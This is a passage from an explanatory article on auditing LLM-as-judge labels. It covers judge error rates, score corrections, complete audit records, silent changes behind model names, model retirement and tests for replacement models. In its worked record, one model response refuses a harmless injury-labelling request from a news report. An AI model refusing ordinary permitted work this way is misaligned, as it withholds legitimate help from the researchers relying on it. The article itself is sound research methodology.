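| A perfect system | 100% | 0 | 90% |
| A copy of the labeller | 90% | 100 | 100% |

System A beats system B by ten points although it is less accurate, and both A and the copy beat the perfect system.

Real leaderboards show the same pattern. In the test by Kim and colleagues, the graders inflated the scores of weaker models. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they could not give credit for correct answers to questions they had got wrong. The problem therefore grows as new systems become more accurate than the labeller.

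A panel of different models helps only as far as their errors differ, and Kohli's nine models counted as about two independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that in up to 28% of comparisons between systems, one system seemed significantly better only when the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. Most evaluations still treat the judge's output as the truth or rely on fixes such as repeated votes, without estimating error rates, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

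The scores can be corrected, but the judge's error rates must be measured on answers from the system being scored. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 0 is chance level.

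| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected labels put the wrong model ahead, and assuming equal error rates made the mistake much larger. Only the last method put the right model ahead, and it still exaggerated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, and making weaker claims when they are low or differ between systems. With a judge this inaccurate, it would be better to spend the effort on human labels for a few hundred answers from each system.

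A correct ranking of systems doesn't show that the labels are good. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites a study in which automated scores ranked systems in the same order as people did, but agreement on individual items ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. Such labels may rank today's systems correctly but fail on a new one that makes different errors, so they should be compared with human labels item by item.

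The circularity is easy to overlook when an answer key mixes human and model labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used a code-quality test suite of 54 cases. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Every agent and judge in the study came from the same model family. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with a model. Anyone with a mixed answer key should report the scores on the human-labelled items separately, and have people label more items if there are too few to tell the systems apart.

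## Keeping a record that others can audit

An outsider can separate the human labels in an answer key from the model's only if the researcher recorded where each one came from. Most other checks also need the individual votes, the prompt or the source text, and a table of final labels contains none of these. With a full record, an auditor can work at three levels:

| Audit | What a match establishes | What it leaves open |
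|---|---|---|
| Recompute the vote from the stored responses | The published labels follow from those responses and the stated rule | Whether the responses are genuine and complete, and whether the labels are right |
| Rerun the same configuration | The procedure still gives much the same labels | Whether the labels are right |
| Check a label against its source | The label fits the text under the codebook | How the model reached the label, and whether the text is true |

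Recomputing the vote involves no chance, so every label should match. A single unrecorded step can prevent this. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) had eight models repeatedly list the parts of a prompt, such as its rules and conditions. Sarkar tested some combinations of model and prompt in more than one round. Keeping the round with the larger budget gave perfectly repeatable lists for 28% of combinations, while giving priority to the earliest round gave 20%. Both rules are defensible, but Sarkar at first used the second without recording it.

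A rerun won't match exactly, so the auditor needs to know how much the original runs differed from each other. If they differed on 2% of reports, a rerun of 500 reports should differ from the published labels on about 10. Differences on 25 would suggest a cause other than chance.

Only the check against the source can expose a systematic error. It takes a person's time, so an auditor will usually do it on a sample.

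### One complete record

The record below is for the injury label on the fire report. The model name, hash and other technical details are invented. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code, so an auditor can compare hashes to confirm that a text is the one the model received.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | fire-00317, from a local news site, downloaded 2 October 2026 |
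| Source text | "A fire broke out late on Tuesday at a furniture factory in the harbour district. Crews had it under control by 3 a.m. An ambulance took two night-shift workers to hospital, where doctors treated them for smoke inhalation. Both went home on Wednesday morning." |
| Hash of source text | SHA-256, 9d41…c7e2 (shortened here) |
| Codebook and prompt | Codebook 1.3 and prompt 7, with the full text of both stored beside the dataset |
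| Model and date | examplemodel-2026-08-20, both as requested and as named in the reply; provider's own API; 5 October 2026, 14:02 UTC |
| Settings | Temperature 1, top_p 1, reasoning off, no seed; limits of 500 tokens and 120 seconds |
| Votes | "yes" 4, "cannot tell" 1; five usable responses from six requests |
| Decision rule | Most votes, with at least four usable; a person decides ties (no tie here) |
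| Voted label | "yes", vote share 0.8 |
| Supporting quote | "doctors treated them for smoke inhalation", third sentence |
| Human changes | None; a change would add the old label, new label, person, date and reason |
| Final label | "yes" |

The raw responses belong in the same record:

| Request | Raw response | Parsing result | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `{"quote": "doctors treated them for smoke inhalation", "injury": "yes"}` | Valid | yes |
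| 2 | `{"quote": "treated them for smoke inhalation", "injury": "Yes"}` | Valid after changing "Yes" to "yes" | yes |
| 3 | `{"quote": "doctors treated them for smoke inhalation", "injury": "yes",}` | Valid after removing a comma | yes |
| 4 | `{"quote": "An ambulance took two night-shift workers to hospital", "injury": "cannot tell"}` | Valid | cannot tell |
| 5 | `I can't discuss injuries to individuals.` | Refusal, sent again | none |
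| 6 | `{"quote": "doctors treated them for smoke inhalation", "injury": "yes"}` | Valid | yes |

The record keeps the voted label and the final label in separate fields so that a human correction never overwrites the model's answer. It should store the prompt as text rather than as a link to a provider's website, because the provider may remove it. OpenAI, for example, let customers keep reusable prompts on its platform, then announced that it would shut that feature down on 30 November 2026.

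The record includes the time and length limits because they can cause failures that seem to come from the model. An earlier version of Sarkar's study reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the program logged a connection failure after waiting 60 seconds for a response, and that models that reason at length can take longer. Sarkar removed the claim but could not establish the cause, because the provider had withdrawn the models by then.

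### Reasons and quotes

A response may include a reason, such as "yes, because doctors treated two workers". The model generates this text too, and it may not necessarily describe the computation that produced the label. Even a reason written before the label may leave out something that affected it. For example, the models in Ding's tests avoided option D, and a sensible argument for option B would not have revealed this.

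Models can also be wrong about where their answers came from. Sarkar's prompts contained explicit tags, and the models had to mark which parts of their lists they had copied from those tags and which they had inferred. On average, 18% of the parts marked as copied matched no tag in the prompt.

An auditor can test a stated reason by removing the words it relies on and sending the request several more times. If the label on the fire report is still "yes" without the mention of smoke inhalation, the label didn't depend on it. If the label changes, the words affected it, though they may not have done so in the way the stated reason describes.

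A quote is stronger evidence because anyone can look for it in the source. But as the vibration records showed, a genuine quote can support the wrong value. The quote in request 4, for example, is genuine but stops just before the words about smoke inhalation. A quote can also be irrelevant. If the report had ended by mentioning that an earlier fire at the factory injured six people, a model could have quoted that sentence, even though the codebook excludes earlier fires. The auditor therefore has to read the text around the quote. When the label is "not stated", the auditor has to read the whole report, because no quote can show that something is absent.

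### When the model behind a name changes

The record should contain the most specific model name available and the date of each request, because a model name is often an alias that the provider can point to a different model. Requests for gemini-3-pro-preview have gone to Gemini 3.1 Pro since 9 March 2026, according to Google's release notes. Even a name that includes a date can be redirected. In May 2025, Google pointed gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to a newer version. OpenAI updated the model behind chat-latest on 24 November 2026 and promised more updates, according to its *Changelog*. Many researchers record less detail than this. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* found eight studies that identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

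Even a specific name may not always refer to the same model. Google promises only that its stable models "usually don't change", and Imran and Zaman warn that a version name in an API doesn't guarantee fixed parameters. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for over four months and compared the probabilities of the first token in the replies. They found 37 likely changes. A change in those probabilities may not affect any labels, but a researcher would have had no other sign that the model might have changed.

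Providers also retire models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail, and customers get at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI states a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models, though it gave only three for GPT-4o. A failed request is easier to notice than a redirected alias, which returns labels from another model without an error. Moving to a newer model may also require different settings. Anthropic's latest API version rejects any request that sets a temperature, so a run at 0.3 can't be repeated there with the same setting.

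Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how often model withdrawal affects published work. They searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the 50 most frequently used models and found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the provider had withdrawn the model by publication or was due to withdraw it within two years. That share is now higher because they counted GPT-4o as having no withdrawal date, and it has since been given one. They also used GPT-4o to extract the model names, so nobody will be able to rerun that step through OpenAI's standard API after January 2027.

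Withdrawing a model rules out a rerun but not the other two audits. Sarkar finished testing in June 2026, and by 17 August ten of the study's fifteen models were no longer available. Most of the analyses could still be repeated because Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs.

### What open weights solve

A researcher who archives a model's open weights, the downloadable numbers that define it, can run the same model years later even if the company withdraws it. But the labels also depend on the software, the hardware and the precision of the stored numbers, so the record should include a hash of the weights, their precision, the software version and the type of processor.

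Using an open model through somebody else's servers gives up much of the advantage. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, repeatedly sent a fixed set of prompts to several companies that hosted the same open model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, the responses from the model's own developer stayed stable, while those from the host DeepInfra changed at nearly every check. Another host, Parasail, confirmed that a change flagged in December was due to a switch of hardware. Of the 37 likely changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, 34 were in open-weight models, which shows that open weights don't prevent changes when someone else runs the model. It doesn't show that open models change more often, since hosts of such models made up most of the sample.

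### SILICON's test for a replacement model

If the original model is about to become unavailable, a researcher can look for an open model that labels the data equally well. SILICON, a workflow for labelling text with LLMs that Cheng and colleagues last updated in October 2025, includes a test for this. Several people refine the codebook until they agree with one another, then label a sample. The researcher compares prompts and models against the majority label for each item.

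Cheng and colleagues tried SILICON on seven cases from management research. In four of them, which covered six tasks, they ran the whole workflow with three research assistants per task and 200 to 300 documents. Refining the codebook raised agreement between GPT-4o and the assistants by 0.1 to 0.5 on the kappa scale. Part of this gain arose because the assistants had labelled the documents using the refined version.

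To compare models, they use a logistic regression in which each observation is one model's label for one document:

log-odds of matching the human label = value for GPT-4o + difference for the other model

The standard errors allow for the fact that every model labels the same documents. A model counts as equivalent to GPT-4o if the 95% interval for its difference includes zero. The open model GPT-OSS-120B passed on all six tasks:

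| Task | Kappa, GPT-4o | Kappa, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of business proposal | 0.605 | 0.533 |
| Product attributes in reviews | 0.479 | 0.501 |
| Intent of a customer's message | 0.335 | 0.187 |
| Breakdown in a conversation | 0.566 | 0.617 |
| Whether a description conveys connectedness | 0.632 | 0.602 |
| Kind of connectedness | 0.366 | 0.286 |

"Equivalent" is too strong for some of these results. On customer intent, the open model's kappa is little more than half of GPT-4o's. Kappa here gives partial credit for overlapping sets of labels, while the regression counts only exact matches, so the two can differ. An interval can also include zero because the sample is small. Suppose that on 200 documents, the old model alone is right on 24 and the replacement alone on 14. The old model is 5 percentage points more accurate, with an interval from −1 to 11. The replacement would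 pass because the interval includes zero, although it could be 11 points worse.

A better test sets the largest acceptable difference in advance, such as 5 points either way, and requires the whole interval to lie within it. If the two models were equally accurate and disagreed as often as in this example, about 800 documents would give an 80% chance of passing.

Two models with the same accuracy can also produce different labels. If each is right on 80% of documents, they can differ on as many as 40%. A replacement model therefore can't reproduce the original dataset, but the researcher can repeat the final analysis with its labels to check whether the study's conclusion still holds.

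SILICON's models show how little time there may be to rerun a study. Google shut down Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025, before the paper's latest update, and Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet twelve days after that update. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of October 2026 for o3-mini and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o. After that, only the three open models from the main comparison will remain available. Nobody can now rerun one part of the workflow as published, because it sends items with close votes to GPT-4o and the retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet for extra labels.

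### Dropped attempts and confidential documents

Baumann and colleagues found that searching through prompts and models can produce almost any result. The final configuration doesn't show how many others the researcher tried, so the record should log every attempt. Each entry should give the date, prompt, model, items used, agreement with human labels and, if the configuration was dropped, the reason.

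Cheng and colleagues set a good example for the business proposals by publishing the kappa for all 24 combinations of six prompts and four models. The values range from 0.487 to 0.616, and readers can use them to catch a small error in the text. They write that GPT-4o did best with the plainest version when the codebook was in the system prompt, but their table gives 0.605 for that version and 0.610 for the one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

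When source texts such as patient notes have to stay confidential, the researcher can usually still publish the codebook, prompts, code and parsed votes, which is enough for others to recount the votes. Raw responses need the same protection as the source because they repeat parts of it in their quotes and reasoning. A hash can also reveal a short note, since someone can guess the text, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key, prevents this. To check labels against the sources, an auditor can work inside the organisation that holds them, choose the items at random and publish only the error counts.

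### A test set to rerun after each change

Imran and Zaman's fixed set of expert-labelled items is most useful if the researcher first has the model label it twice with nothing changed. If those two runs differ on 3 items in 100, and a run with a new model version differs from the first on 12, the new version probably affected the labels. The expert labels then show whether they got better or worse. The comparison should use voted labels, with the same number of responses as the main run.

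A second group of items with close votes is worth adding because it gives early warning of a change in the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses inputs on which a model is nearly undecided, because even a tiny change in the model can alter the responses a great deal. These items would exaggerate the change's effect on the whole dataset, so the researcher should report them separately. When a provider announces that it will withdraw a model, the researcher can use the notice period to run the old and new models on both groups.

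### An order of checks for an outside auditor

The first checks below need little more than a computer. The rerun comes last because it costs money and a mismatch can have several causes.

1. Compare the numbers of items, requests and stored responses, and verify the hashes. Ask about anything missing.
2. Recompute every voted label from the raw responses with independently written code.
3. Read the codebook, prompt and log of attempts. Check that the researcher chose the configuration and decision rule before seeing the main result.
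4. Draw a random sample from each label, including both split and unanimous votes. Label each source before opening its record.
5. Where the labels differ, read the text around the quote and look for an error that recurs.
6. Recompute the main result from the final labels, with and without the human changes.
7. Rerun the fixed test set if the model is still available. If it isn't, repeat the main analysis with a replacement.
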